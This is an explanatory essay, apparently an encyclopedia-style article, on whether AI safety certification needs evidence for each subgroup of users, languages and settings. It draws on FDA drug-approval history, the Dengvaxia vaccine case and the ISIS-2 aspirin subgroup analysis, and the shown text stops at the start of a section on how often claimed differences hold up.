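# Requiring subgroup-specific evidence before certifying that an AI system behaves safely

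## How an average can hide harm to a subgroup

Subgroup-specific evidence shows how a product performs for a subset of the people, languages or settings it will be used with, when that subset has a trait that might affect the product's safety. The idea comes from medicine. Drug regulators found that the average result of a clinical trial could look good while particular patients came to harm, so they made rules about who must take part in trials and what a medicine's label must tell doctors. AI developers now face a similar problem. Before release, they test a system on a large set of cases and often report a pooled result, which is a single failure rate across all the cases. Whoever certifies the system (formally decides that it is safe enough for a stated use) then has to judge how well that rate reflects the system's safety for a small group.

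### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe answer 0.1% of the time in 99% of its use, and 10% of the time in the remaining 1%. The pooled failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.099% + 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

A certifier whose limit is a pooled failure rate of 0.5% would pass this chatbot. Yet the small group gets unsafe answers at 100 times the rate of everyone else, and receives about half of all unsafe answers. If the chatbot has a billion users, and the small group's 1% of use comes from 1% of them, the group is ten million people. With the majority's rate unchanged, the small group's failure rate could rise to about 40% before the pooled rate reached the limit.

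The shares in that sum describe the test set, which may not resemble actual use. The same chatbot scores 0.1% if testers leave the small group out, but if they draw half their cases from that group, it scores about 5% and fails, at ten times the limit.

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, give the example of a test set with 90 data points from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong has an accuracy of 90%, even though it does not work at all for group B. They recommend disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each subgroup, and compare it to the FDA's rules for clinical trials. Among the studies they cite, one found that five commercial speech-recognition systems made far more errors with Black speakers than with white ones, and another found that six object-classification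 systems did worse on household photographs from lower-income countries.

### How a drug gets approved

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. According to the FDA's *Drug Approval Process*, the company first tests the drug on animals and then applies to test it on people. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers and is used to find the most frequent side effects. Phase 2 involves hundreds of patients with the disease and gives a first indication of whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves thousands and covers different populations, doses and combinations with other drugs.

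In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who take a placebo or another treatment. Some patients get better or worse regardless of treatment, and the comparison separates the drug's effect from everything else. In medicine, a subgroup difference means that the gap in outcomes between drug and control is wider in one group of patients than in another. Trial statisticians call this an interaction. Older patients have more heart attacks than younger ones, so a higher count among older patients on a drug does little to prove an interaction.

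The company then submits its data with a proposed label, the official statement of what the drug is for, who should take it, at what dose and with what warnings. Approval covers that stated use. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA reasons that every drug has adverse effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks under the conditions on the label. After release, the company sends in periodic safety updates, doctors and patients report problems, and the FDA can add warnings, restrict use or, rarely, take the drug off the market.

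In February 2026, Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that the agency would by default ask for one pivotal trial, the large trial on which approval mainly rests, instead of two. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they concede that a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive for an inert substance from 250 to 6 in 10,000, but argue that modern biology supplies other grounds for confidence. With only one trial, who takes part matters more, because there is no second trial that might include a group the first left out. The FDA's draft guidance, which is not binding, accordingly recommends that eligibility reflect the intended users by age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), adds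 that under the draft the FDA would weigh consistency across subgroups and might require more trials where one is not representative enough.

What Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* depends on the regulator requiring tests and being able to veto the product based on the results. The veto gives companies their reason to test. Benamouzig and Carpenter point out in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that a company earns nothing from a new molecule until a regulator authorises it, and that a worldwide system of experiments depends on this.

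### How an AI model gets evaluated

In an AI safety evaluation, testers write or generate prompts that might draw out harmful behaviour, run the model on them, and have a grader mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The failure rate is the number of unsafe answers divided by the total. The grader may be a person, but at scale it is usually another language model, called a model judge. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) used software to turn written safety policies into adversarial prompts, tested 20 commercial models in 10 domains, and scored the answers with an AI rater that he had checked against human judgments. The models' mean safety scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, with each mean pooling results over ten kinds of harm.

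AI tests normally have no control group. The tester compares the failure rate with a limit or with an earlier model's rate, so a subgroup difference means a real difference between two groups' failure rates.

The company that built a model nearly always decides whether to release it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a detailed example of what such a company publishes. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and made the launch decision with input from outside testers.

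Governments have taken some steps toward outside oversight, but for most AI systems "certification" still means that the developer has satisfied itself that the system is safe. A US order of June 2026 set up a 30-day review before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes it as voluntary, with no power for the government to approve or block a launch. By October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, was calling the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system, though its text was not public and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. California has a transparency act for frontier models, and *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi et al. (2026), examines its first year. Britain has a testing body, the AI Security Institute,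 and American developers may again show it models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to make independent testing compulsory, arguing that it could cut Britain off from technology developed abroad.

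### Which groups an AI test can miss

A subgroup in AI testing can be a set of people, a language or a setting.

A system can work better for some people than for others, as with the speech-recognition errors above. People also differ in user context, meaning facts such as illness, debt or age that affect whether an answer is safe for them. Fasting advice that suits a healthy adult may harm someone with diabetes.

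Language matters because developers have far more text for training and testing in some languages than in others. Languages with little such text are called low-resource languages. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that output quality varies by language.

Settings are the conditions of use, such as lighting and pose for a camera. For a language model, they include the instructions a company adds before every conversation and whether the model only talks or also acts. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a business that uses the same model without them gets different behaviour. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 on harmful requests in chat and 0.30 on AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools. The two test sets differ, so the setting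 may not explain the whole gap. But if agent tasks made up 1% of a combined test, the pooled rate would be about 0.3%, and the model would pass the 0.5% limit of the worked example. Readers can see the gap because xAI published the two rates separately.

A group can also drop out of sight in different ways, and each needs a different repair.

A subgroup may be missing from the test entirely. Barocas and colleagues describe how this happens by accident. If testers try a face-identification system only on photographs in which software has already detected a face, the test excludes people whose faces the software missed. Reanalyzing the results cannot show how the system performs on those people, so someone has to collect new cases.

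A test set may include too few members of a subgroup. Darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard face datasets. Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that guesses gender from a photograph, treated this as too few and used a new dataset built from the parliamentary portraits of six countries. It found higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. How many cases are enough is a statistical question, and the number may be hard to reach for very small groups.

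The group may also be present in adequate numbers while nobody reports its result, as in the 90-and-10 example. The tester already has the data, so this is the easiest failure to fix if the records show which group each case belongs to, but they often don't.

### Where the comparison with drugs is weak

Evidence about small groups accumulates slowly, which is a bigger problem for AI models than for drugs because the models change constantly. FDA's *Step 5*, an explanation of monitoring after approval, notes that a company generally needs the agency's permission before changing a drug's formulation, labelling or dosage strength. The drug therefore stays essentially the same, and the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients over years. By contrast, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page has two separate entries for October 2026 updates that involve one model, GPT-6 Luna. Other companies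 then retrain models for their own purposes or build them into larger systems, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that either step can alter the risk. Even identifying the product can be difficult. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic has to state which of them it used for each test. A certifier who combines several years of reports from a rarely used language may therefore be combining evidence about several different models.

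The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that regulators test a drug with a stated purpose against an agreed end point, whereas the makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. AI's harms are also harder to list than a drug's. Carpenter and Ezell contrast liver damage, which researchers have long known how to look for and measure, with AI harms that nobody has yet imagined. Testers who attack a model to find its flaws tend to try scenarios they have already thought of, so they can easily overlook problems that affect a small group.

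AI Now describes doctors, insurers and others as a second line of defence in medicine when the regulator has not been rigorous enough. It finds no comparable professional duty around AI. A warning on a drug label reaches someone trained to act on it, but the people at risk from an AI system may never see the warning in its system card.

These are serious objections to copying the FDA, though Carpenter and Ezell do not say that approval regulation for AI is impossible. The objections do not change the fact that an average can hide harm to a subgroup in any product with unequal failure rates. Testing subgroups is also easier for AI than for drugs. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million, and it can take years. A tester can translate a set of prompts and run them again in days, without exposing patients to harm.

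### Four positions

People who accept this still disagree about what a certifier should demand. Some would require adequate evidence from each subgroup before any approval. Others would trust the pooled result unless there is good reason to expect a real difference between subgroups, since many apparent differences are due to chance. A middle course is to approve the system only for the groups and uses that the evidence covers, and to state those limits on a label. Still others would release the system on reasonable overall evidence and rely on monitoring to find harms that no test of practical size would have caught.

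Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English refuses it just as reliably in Zulu. If it does, a separate Zulu test adds little and the pooled result looks sufficient; otherwise, the English result is almost useless for judging how safe the model is for Zulu speakers. It is also uncertain whether pooled results hold for users whose illness, debts or age make an ordinary answer dangerous. Even where a difference is likely, testers may be unable to gather enough cases to distinguish it from chance, and someone must first choose among the practically endless ways to divide people into groups. Developers will respond to a certifier's requirements, perhaps by testing more widely, or perhaps by tuning their models to the listed groups and neglecting the rest.

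## The case for requiring evidence from each group before approval

When a product gets a good pooled result, testers may have found it safe for a small group's members, or they may hardly have tested it on them. Supporters of a subgroup requirement think that a certifier who cannot tell which is true should refuse approval.

Supporters of the requirement argue that if a certifier does not check whether a system harms a group, people in that group become the test subjects when they use it after release. They never agreed to take part in a test, and there may be no one recording what happens to them. Volunteers in a drug trial at least sign a consent form, and doctors watch them for side effects.

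When a product's safety for a group is unknown, supporters think the burden of proof should fall on the company, which profits from approval, knows the product best and can pay for the tests. Drug law already puts the burden there for the product as a whole, because a company may not sell a drug until it has shown that the drug works and is safe. Supporters think good evidence about nine tenths of the patients should not excuse the company from showing this for the other tenth.

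Patient advocates have asked the FDA to withhold approval when a company has not gathered the necessary subgroup data, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Carrots And Sticks Are Best Way To Get Subgroup Data*. Martin Makary, the former FDA commissioner, took a milder position. AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026) quotes him as believing that anyone who extends trial results to the general population should have results from the populations concerned.

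Aspirin shows why supporters of this requirement distrust results taken from another group. *Twenty years and still counting* (Mazure and Jones, 2015), a history of US policy on women in medical research, describes a 1989 trial of aspirin for preventing heart disease that enrolled 22,071 men and no women. Taking aspirin every other day substantially reduced first heart attacks in men aged 50 and over. Women and their doctors had to guess whether women would benefit too until 2005, when results came out from a trial of nearly 40,000 women. In that trial, aspirin lowered the risk of stroke in women aged 65 and over but did not reduce coronary artery disease in younger women. A doctor who applied the men's result to a 55-year-old woman during those 16 years would have been wrong about the main benefit.

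Mazure and Jones also cite a 2001 report by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO). It found that eight of ten prescription drugs withdrawn from the US market since 1997 had posed greater health risks to women than to men. That count is weaker evidence than the aspirin trials, because a drug that mostly women take will injure more women even if it is equally dangerous to both sexes.

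A strict certifier would require enough evidence to be reasonably confident that each group's failure rate is below the limit. A looser one would require only enough cases from each group to catch a large difference. US drug policy has never adopted the strict standard. Over half a century, it has at different times called for researchers to enrol certain groups, analyse their results separately or report those results, but approval has seldom depended on the findings.

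### From keeping women out to bringing them in

US policy on women in trials began as an attempt to protect them from research. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the drug thalidomide, taken by pregnant women, caused severe limb deformities in thousands of babies around the world. *The problem with one-size-fits-all medicine*, a 2026 paper on sex differences in immunity, recounts that the United States escaped the worst of the harm because the FDA had insisted on more evidence before approval. In 1962 Congress gave the agency the power to demand evidence that a drug works.

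Thalidomide was a subgroup failure, since the severe harm was to fetuses and not to the adults who took the drug. One possible lesson was to learn more about a drug's effects in pregnancy before selling it, but the FDA's 1977 guideline on drug testing reflected a different lesson, to keep women who might become pregnant away from experimental drugs.

According to *Gender Studies in Product Development*, an FDA workshop summary, the agency's 1977 guideline recommended keeping women who could become pregnant out of phase 1 and early phase 2 trials until the company had studied the drug's effects on reproduction and had some evidence that it worked. The guideline made an exception for women with life-threatening diseases. Investigators responded by excluding women from trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *General Considerations for the Clinical Evaluation of Drugs (1977)*.

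Critics objected that the FDA was assuming women could not avoid pregnancy, and was deciding for them that protecting a possible fetus outweighed everything else. Women's health groups added that the policy also discouraged researchers from enrolling women in later trials, which it did not cover. Under the burden-of-proof argument, exclusion had only moved the risk from perhaps a few dozen women in an early trial to the millions who could take the approved drug with less known about its effects on them.

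The FDA recommended in 1988 that companies analyse safety and effectiveness by sex, race and age. Four years later the GAO found that women were significantly underrepresented in the trials of about 60% of the drugs it surveyed, and that for most drugs nobody had analysed whether men and women responded differently.

In July 1993 the FDA dropped the 1977 restriction. The FDA (1993) explained that ethics boards, investigators and patients should have more say in whether women took part and how to avoid exposing a fetus. The new guideline encouraged companies to enrol both sexes and look for differences in the results, but did not require them to do either. Mazure and Jones report that the agency saw no regulatory basis for routinely requiring women in particular trials. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, told the workshop that the agency expected reasonable representation but no rigid quotas.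 The analyses would mostly be descriptive, combining data from several trials afterwards to look for a pattern rather than testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

### A duty to analyse, and a duty to report

Congress went further in the same year for publicly funded research. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, to include women and members of minority groups. They must also design clinical trials to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects these groups differently from other participants. Researchers may not cite cost as a reason for leaving these groups out.

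The NIH Revitalization Act had limited reach. When the NIH put the Act into practice in 1994, the agency applied its requirement to analyze results by group only to phase 3 trials. The NIH guidelines also define a valid analysis as an unbiased one, which need not have enough participants to detect a difference between groups reliably, so a trial with 30 women can qualify. And because the Act attaches conditions to grants, it does not bind a company that pays for its own trial and takes the results to the FDA.

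The FDA's own binding rule, issued in 1998, requires a company applying for approval to present its safety and effectiveness data separately by sex, age and race. The company does not have to enrol extra participants, and Mazure and Jones point out that it does not have to analyse or discuss the figures either. A rule added in 2000 lets the agency halt research on a drug for a life-threatening disease if the researchers exclude men or women with the disease because of a perceived risk to their fertility or future children. That rule sets no minimum number of either sex.

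US law comes closest to the burden-of-proof argument in its rules on testing drugs in children. Doctors had long given children drugs tested only on adults, at doses they had to estimate, and companies had little commercial reason to run paediatric trials. In 1997 Congress let companies earn six extra months of protection from competitors by carrying out paediatric studies at the FDA's request, and it renewed this incentive in the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002. The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 made some studies compulsory. A company that applies to sell a new active ingredient, or an existing one for a new use or in a new form, must assess the drug's safety and effectiveness in the relevant age groups of children.

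That requires companies to produce evidence, whereas the 1998 rule only covers how they present the evidence they already have. But Congress let the FDA relax the requirement. The agency can waive the assessment, for example when children do not get the disease, or defer it so that adults need not wait for the drug. It can also accept adult trials as evidence that the drug works in children, if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both. Congress agreed that companies should carry the burden of proof for children, but did not want missing paediatric evidence to delay approval for everyone else.

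### Diversity action plans

The next attempt, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, addressed enrolment by requiring companies to submit a diversity action plan for each phase 3 or other pivotal trial. RAPS's *FDA misses congressional deadline to update clinical trial diversity guidance* explains that the plan must set enrolment goals by age group, sex, race and ethnicity, and may also cover where participants live and how well off they are. The duty is only to have a plan, and Citeline's *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plans Required Under US Funding Bill* notes that Congress gave the FDA no authority to order studies after approval if a trial misses its goals.

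The FDA published draft guidance on the plans in June 2024, six months late. According to AJMC's *FDA Quietly Removes Draft Guidance on Diversity in Clinical Trials* (2025), companies would have had to justify their goals and describe how they would reach them, for example by working with local health advocates or loosening eligibility criteria. Final guidance was due by June 2025.

The FDA never published the final guidance. In January 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, the agency removed the draft from its website without explanation. DiAngelo (2025), in *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*, shows that this mattered more than the loss of a draft usually would, because the duty under the 2022 Act applies only to trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after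 the FDA publishes final guidance. The duty is law, but it binds nobody until the agency publishes that guidance.

FDA's draft *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) was still marked "Not for implementation" in August 2026. A court order in February 2025 forced the government to restore web pages it had removed, including the draft's, which came back with a disclaimer in which the administration rejects "gender ideology" and disowns the page. The document itself may not have returned with the page. The Front Room's entry of the same title, in an online library of regulatory documents, records that the PDF was missing in May.

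Support for the plans has not strictly followed party lines. In a May 2026 report, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee directed the FDA to continue implementing the 2022 requirement. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that such reports lack the force of law, though agencies usually try to comply, and that some companies still submit plans voluntarily. AJMC describes the committee as pressing the FDA to "keep enforcing" the requirement, but there is nothing to enforce until final guidance appears.

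In December 2025, the FDA issued separate final guidance, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which makes recommendations on enrolment but does not require diversity action plans. It covers sex, race, ethnicity and age, as well as traits that the diversity plans did not centre on, such as organ damage, other illnesses, disabilities and very high or low body weight. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues New Guidance for Enhancing Participation in Drug Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that the FDA advises against automatically excluding elderly, thin or obese patients, and favours relaxing strict phase 2 criteria before phase 3. The agency also wants trials to include enough women to detect differences that would matter in treatment. The 2020 version had "diversity" in its title, but the new title does not.

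A company seeking approval for its own drug therefore has few binding duties about subgroups. It must present the data it has by sex, age and race, and assess the drug in children unless the FDA waives or defers the assessment. Other measures concerning subgroups are only recommended. Even the binding rules may not have changed who takes part in trials.

### Dengvaxia

The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia is the strongest case for this position because the pooled result was favourable and correct, but the vaccine still made some children sicker.

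Mosquitoes spread four types of dengue virus. A person who recovers from one type is thought to be immune to it for life but can still catch the other three. The second infection carries the highest risk of severe dengue, in which plasma leaks from the blood vessels and organs can fail. A vaccine that acts like a mild first infection could therefore protect people who have already had dengue, but make the first real infection as dangerous as a second for a child who has never had it.

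Sanofi Pasteur tested its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, in two phase 3 trials in ten countries. One enrolled 10,275 children aged 2 to 14 in Asia, and the other enrolled 20,869 aged 9 to 16 in Latin America. About two children got the vaccine for every one in the control group. *Safety Overview of a Recombinant Live-Attenuated Tetravalent Dengue Vaccine* combines these trials with an earlier one in Thailand. In the 25 months after the first dose, vaccinated children were hospitalized with dengue at a third of the rate of the controls (relative risk 0.33, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.43), and their rate of severe dengue was about three quarters lower. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. The intervals for both results were well below 1, the value for no effect.

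*Dengue vaccine*, a policy article from 2016, reports that in the third year, among Asian children who had been 2 to 5 years old at their first dose, the risk of hospital treatment for dengue was 7.45 times as high with the vaccine as without it. The confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 314, so the size of the increase was very uncertain. Children aged 9 and over showed no such increase. Sanofi therefore sought approval only for people aged 9 and over, and regulators began to grant it in December 2015.

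The harm turned out to depend less on age than on whether a child had already had dengue. Small children are less likely to have had it, so the harm could have come from their age or from their lack of any previous infection. The World Health Organization's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018), which its vaccine advisers used to revise their advice, explains why nobody could tell at first. Many dengue infections cause no symptoms, so only a blood sample from before the first dose can show whether a child had already been infected, and the investigators had taken such samples from only 10% to 20% of participants.

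In April 2016 Sanofi showed the WHO's advisers the results for the children with samples. Among those aged 9 to 16 who had never had dengue, 7 of 382 vaccinated children (1.8%) had gone to hospital with dengue or developed severe dengue, compared with 4 of 204 controls (2.0%). Although the rates were similar, 11 cases were too few to show that the vaccine was harmless. A standard calculation gives a relative risk of 0.93 with a 95% interval of about 0.28 to 3.2, so the data were consistent with anything from a 70% reduction in cases to a tripling.

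The totals also combined two periods with different patterns. In the first two years, there were no cases among the vaccinated children and two among the controls. Afterwards, there were seven cases among the vaccinated children (1.9%) and three among the controls (1.5%). Early protection may have offset later harm in the totals, though with so few cases, chance could also explain the pattern.

The advisers concluded that the data were insufficient to rule out a danger to people who had never been infected, and asked Sanofi for more. Meanwhile, they recommended that countries consider the vaccine only where about 70% or more of the target age group had already had dengue. In the same month, the Philippines began the first public programme, which aimed to vaccinate almost 750,000 pupils at 6,000 schools. A second Philippine programme, for almost 450,000 children and adolescents, began in June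 2017.

Sanofi's further analysis was possible only because the investigators happened to have kept blood drawn from every participant a month after the third dose. An ordinary antibody test on that blood could not distinguish past infection from vaccination. But Dengvaxia is built on a yellow fever vaccine and does not contain the dengue version of the NS1 protein, so antibodies against dengue NS1 indicated infection rather than vaccination.

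The test wrongly classified 31% of never-infected people as previously infected, and vaccination slightly raised the readings. The researchers therefore combined the results with age, country and other information to estimate whether each child had been infected before the first dose. They then compared all 644 hospital cases with a random tenth of the participants.

Sanofi announced the findings on 29 November 2017. The full reanalysis, *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2018), gives these figures for dengue hospitalizations over five years. The hazard ratio compares hospitalization rates in vaccinated and control children, and a value above 1 means a higher rate with the vaccine.

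| Children, by past dengue and age | Vaccinated | Control | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected, 2–16 | 3.06% | 1.87% | 1.75 (1.14–2.70) |
| Never infected, 9–16 | 1.57% | 1.09% | 1.41 (0.74–2.68) |
| Previously infected, 2–16 | 0.75% | 2.47% | 0.32 (0.23–0.45) |
| Previously infected, 9–16 | 0.38% | 1.88% | 0.21 (0.14–0.31) |

Severe dengue followed the same pattern. For never-infected children of all ages, the WHO paper gives a hazard ratio of 2.87 (1.09 to 7.61). In the approved age group, 4.0 per 1,000 vaccinated never-infected children developed severe dengue over five years, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 unvaccinated ones. Among previously infected children, the rates were 1.0 with the vaccine and 4.8 without.

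The harm was hard to see in the average. At these rates, among 1,000 children aged 9 and over in a place where 70% have had dengue, about 3.9 would develop severe dengue within five years without the vaccine, and about 1.9 would with it. The vaccine would roughly halve severe disease overall, but it would prevent about 2.7 cases among the 700 previously infected children and cause about 0.7 among the other 300.

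The evidence of harm in the approved age group remained inconclusive. The intervals for hospital treatment and severe dengue both include 1. The US vaccine advisory committee's *Dengue Vaccine* (2021) gives a relative risk of 2.44 (0.47 to 12.56) for severe dengue. The committee attributed the uncertainty to the small number of cases. A later six-year follow-up, summarised in *Efficacy, Immunogenicity, Safety, and Evidence Independence of CYD-TDV and TAK-003 Dengue Vaccines*, also found a higher but statistically uncertain risk of severe dengue in never-infected participants aged 9 and over.

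There is still good reason to believe the harm was real. The increase was statistically clear when the researchers included younger children, and it was expected from the biology. If the vaccine mimics a first infection, vaccinated children who have never had dengue should face about the same risk as unvaccinated children who have had it once. The rates of severe disease in these two groups were 4.0 and 4.8 per 1,000, respectively.

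By then health workers in the Philippines had vaccinated about 830,000 children. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that 15% of these children had never had dengue, which puts about 125,000 at possible extra risk. If the trial results held there, the vaccine would still prevent about 18 hospital admissions for each one it caused, and about 10 severe cases for each one.

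In December 2017 the WHO advised vaccinating only people who had already had dengue, and Sanofi said it would change the vaccine's label to match. The following April the WHO's working group proposed a blood test before vaccination as the preferred policy, even though no rapid test had yet been validated for the purpose. It objected to vaccinating everyone partly because this would knowingly put an identifiable group at increased risk. It left an exception for places where at least 80% of nine-year-olds had had dengue. By September 2018 the vaccine was recommended for people aged 9 to 45 with evidence of a previous infection, according to *Efficacy of Dengue Vaccines in the Prevention of Severe Dengue in Children*.

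Requiring adequate evidence for never-infected children before approval would have protected those children in the Philippines. But if regulators had refused the vaccine altogether while Sanofi gathered that evidence, four children would have developed severe dengue for every one spared it, based on the WHO's figures for an area where 70% of people had already been infected.

The US inclusion rules would not have helped, because none of them mentions past infection. The investigators had enrolled many people who had never had dengue, but had not recorded which participants they were. This group made up between 20% and 30% of participants aged 9 and over, or more than 4,000 children in the Latin American trial alone.

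### Applying the argument to AI

A developer that tests a chatbot's safety only in English and releases it in a hundred languages leaves speakers of the other 99 to discover its failures. The burden-of-proof argument applies here with little change, because these users did not agree to be test subjects and the developer could have run the tests. They also cannot easily protect themselves, since a user who gets a dangerous answer in Zulu has no way of knowing that the same question in English gets a safe one.

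The three kinds of drug rule have close equivalents in AI certification. An enrolment rule would require the developer to include Zulu prompts in its safety tests. An analysis rule would require enough of them to compare Zulu with English, and a reporting rule would require the developer to publish the Zulu failure rate separately. As with drugs, a developer could comply with all three and still release a model that does badly in Zulu, unless the certifier also makes approval depend on the Zulu results.

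AI testers do not face the dilemma that the FDA faced in 1977. Learning how a drug affects pregnant women requires exposing some of them to it, but a tester can ask a chatbot a pregnant user's question without endangering anyone.

Dengvaxia also suggests where AI tests are likely to go wrong. A tester can see what language a prompt is in, but illness, debt and age, like past dengue infection, can change the risk without being visible. Suppose a test set contains a thousand questions about fasting, and a model judge marks the answers as safe for a healthy adult. Many people with diabetes might ask the same questions, but the results don't show whether the answers are safe for them, because no prompt mentions the illness. Sanofi could go back to stored blood to find out who had been infected before. A one-line prompt contains no such record, so a tester would have to write new cases that state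 the user's condition.

The weak point of this requirement is the number of possible groups. The 1998 FDA rule covers only three traits, but a certifier who required separate evidence for every combination of language, illness, age and income would never approve a chatbot.

### Why including a group may not be enough

Critics reply first that a test can include a group without producing a reliable result for it. Sanofi's 2016 Dengvaxia figures, for example, included a separate result for never-infected children aged 9 to 16, but that result was wrong, or at least useless. A regulator that required only a reported result for each group would have received a table in which the vaccine looked safe.

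Testing each group in proportion to its use can mislead a certifier about small groups in either direction. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 prompts, divided this way, and the certifier's limit is a failure rate of 0.5%. A group with 1% of the use gets 100 prompts. If the model's true failure rate for that group is 1%, twice the limit, there is still a 37% chance that the test will find no unsafe answers. If the true rate is a safe 0.1%, there is about a 10% chance of at least one unsafe answer, which would make the measured rate 1% or more and the model would appear to fail for that group. When there are many groups, some of the apparent failures will be due to chance.

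King & Spalding criticizes the FDA's December 2025 guidance for seeking more women and more members of racial and ethnic minorities in trials without explaining how the agency will decide whether a worse result in one of these groups is real or merely "play of chance". The firm is equally critical of the FDA's habit of asking for further studies after approval when the agency is unsure, because patients in these groups will be taking the drug in the meantime. This second criticism is the burden-of-proof argument again. The two sides can agree that the evidence is poor and still draw opposite conclusions. A supporter of subgroup requirements would refuse approval until the company has tested more people from the group. A critic would answer that a certifier who does this will reject many safe products only because the groups are small.

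The NIH guidelines offer a partial answer by basing the amount of evidence required on what earlier studies found. If those studies suggest that a treatment works differently in men and women, researchers must enrol enough of each to answer the trial's main question separately for both. If they leave the matter open, researchers must include both sexes and analyse the difference without bias, but they need not enrol enough people to measure it precisely. That principle would have required a blood sample from every child before the first dose of Dengvaxia, because a second dengue infection was known to be the most dangerous.

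## The case for trusting the pooled result

Many trial statisticians would extend the NIH's principle to approval, because they think differences between groups are rarely big enough to change a treatment decision. People share most of their biology, so a drug that prevents deaths in most patients probably prevents them in a small group too. If the trial's estimate for that group shows no benefit, the most likely explanation is usually chance.

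Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, accepts that doctors need to know which patients a treatment helps most, but argues that trials can seldom identify those patients. Comparisons between subgroups often miss real differences. Chance also produces so many false differences that doctors who act on them could treat millions of people wrongly, or wrongly leave them untreated. Peto advises taking the overall proportional effect, such as a 20% cut in deaths, as a rough guide for every group, and giving little weight to each group's separate result.

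A group's own figure is off by chance, typically by an amount s that shrinks as the group gets larger. The pooled figure has little chance error, but it is off by d, the amount by which the group truly differs from the average. The expected squared errors are about s² and d², so the pooled figure is the better estimate for the group whenever d is smaller than s. For a small group s is large, so the group's own figure is better only if the group differs greatly from the average.

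### Aspirin and the star signs

The best-known illustration comes from ISIS-2, a 1988 trial in more than 17,000 people with a suspected heart attack. Aspirin clearly worked. Within a month, 9.4% of the patients assigned to it had died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those assigned a placebo. The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign:

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
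|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for Libras and Geminis but appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns. The investigators picked the two least promising signs after seeing the results. They chose astrology because no doctor would believe it affects how aspirin works, and they wanted to show that a long list of subgroups will include apparent failures even when a drug works for everyone.

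If aspirin works equally well for patients of every astrological sign, a group with a twelfth of the patients still has about a 7% chance of showing no benefit. The chance that at least one of the twelve signs shows no benefit is about 56%.

One objection is that nobody has a reason to expect a difference between star signs, whereas there may be good reasons to expect one between men and women or between children and adults. Peto allows for this. He would take a single planned comparison, with its direction predicted, somewhat more seriously than others. For example, researchers expected clot-dissolving drugs to work better the sooner a heart attack patient received them, so some trials planned that comparison in advance. A comparison by past infection in the Dengvaxia trials would have met those conditions.

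Patients have lost out because regulators believed a subgroup result. A 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 people who had had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief episode resembling a stroke, seemed to show that aspirin did not help women, but only 179 of the participants were women. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the FDA still approved aspirin for use after such attacks in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

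Mazure and Jones describe the opposite mistake, relying on the men's result for preventing first heart attacks, which turned out not to hold for younger women. A certifier who followed Peto would have been right about aspirin after a transient ischaemic attack but wrong about aspirin for healthy women.

### How often claimed differences hold up

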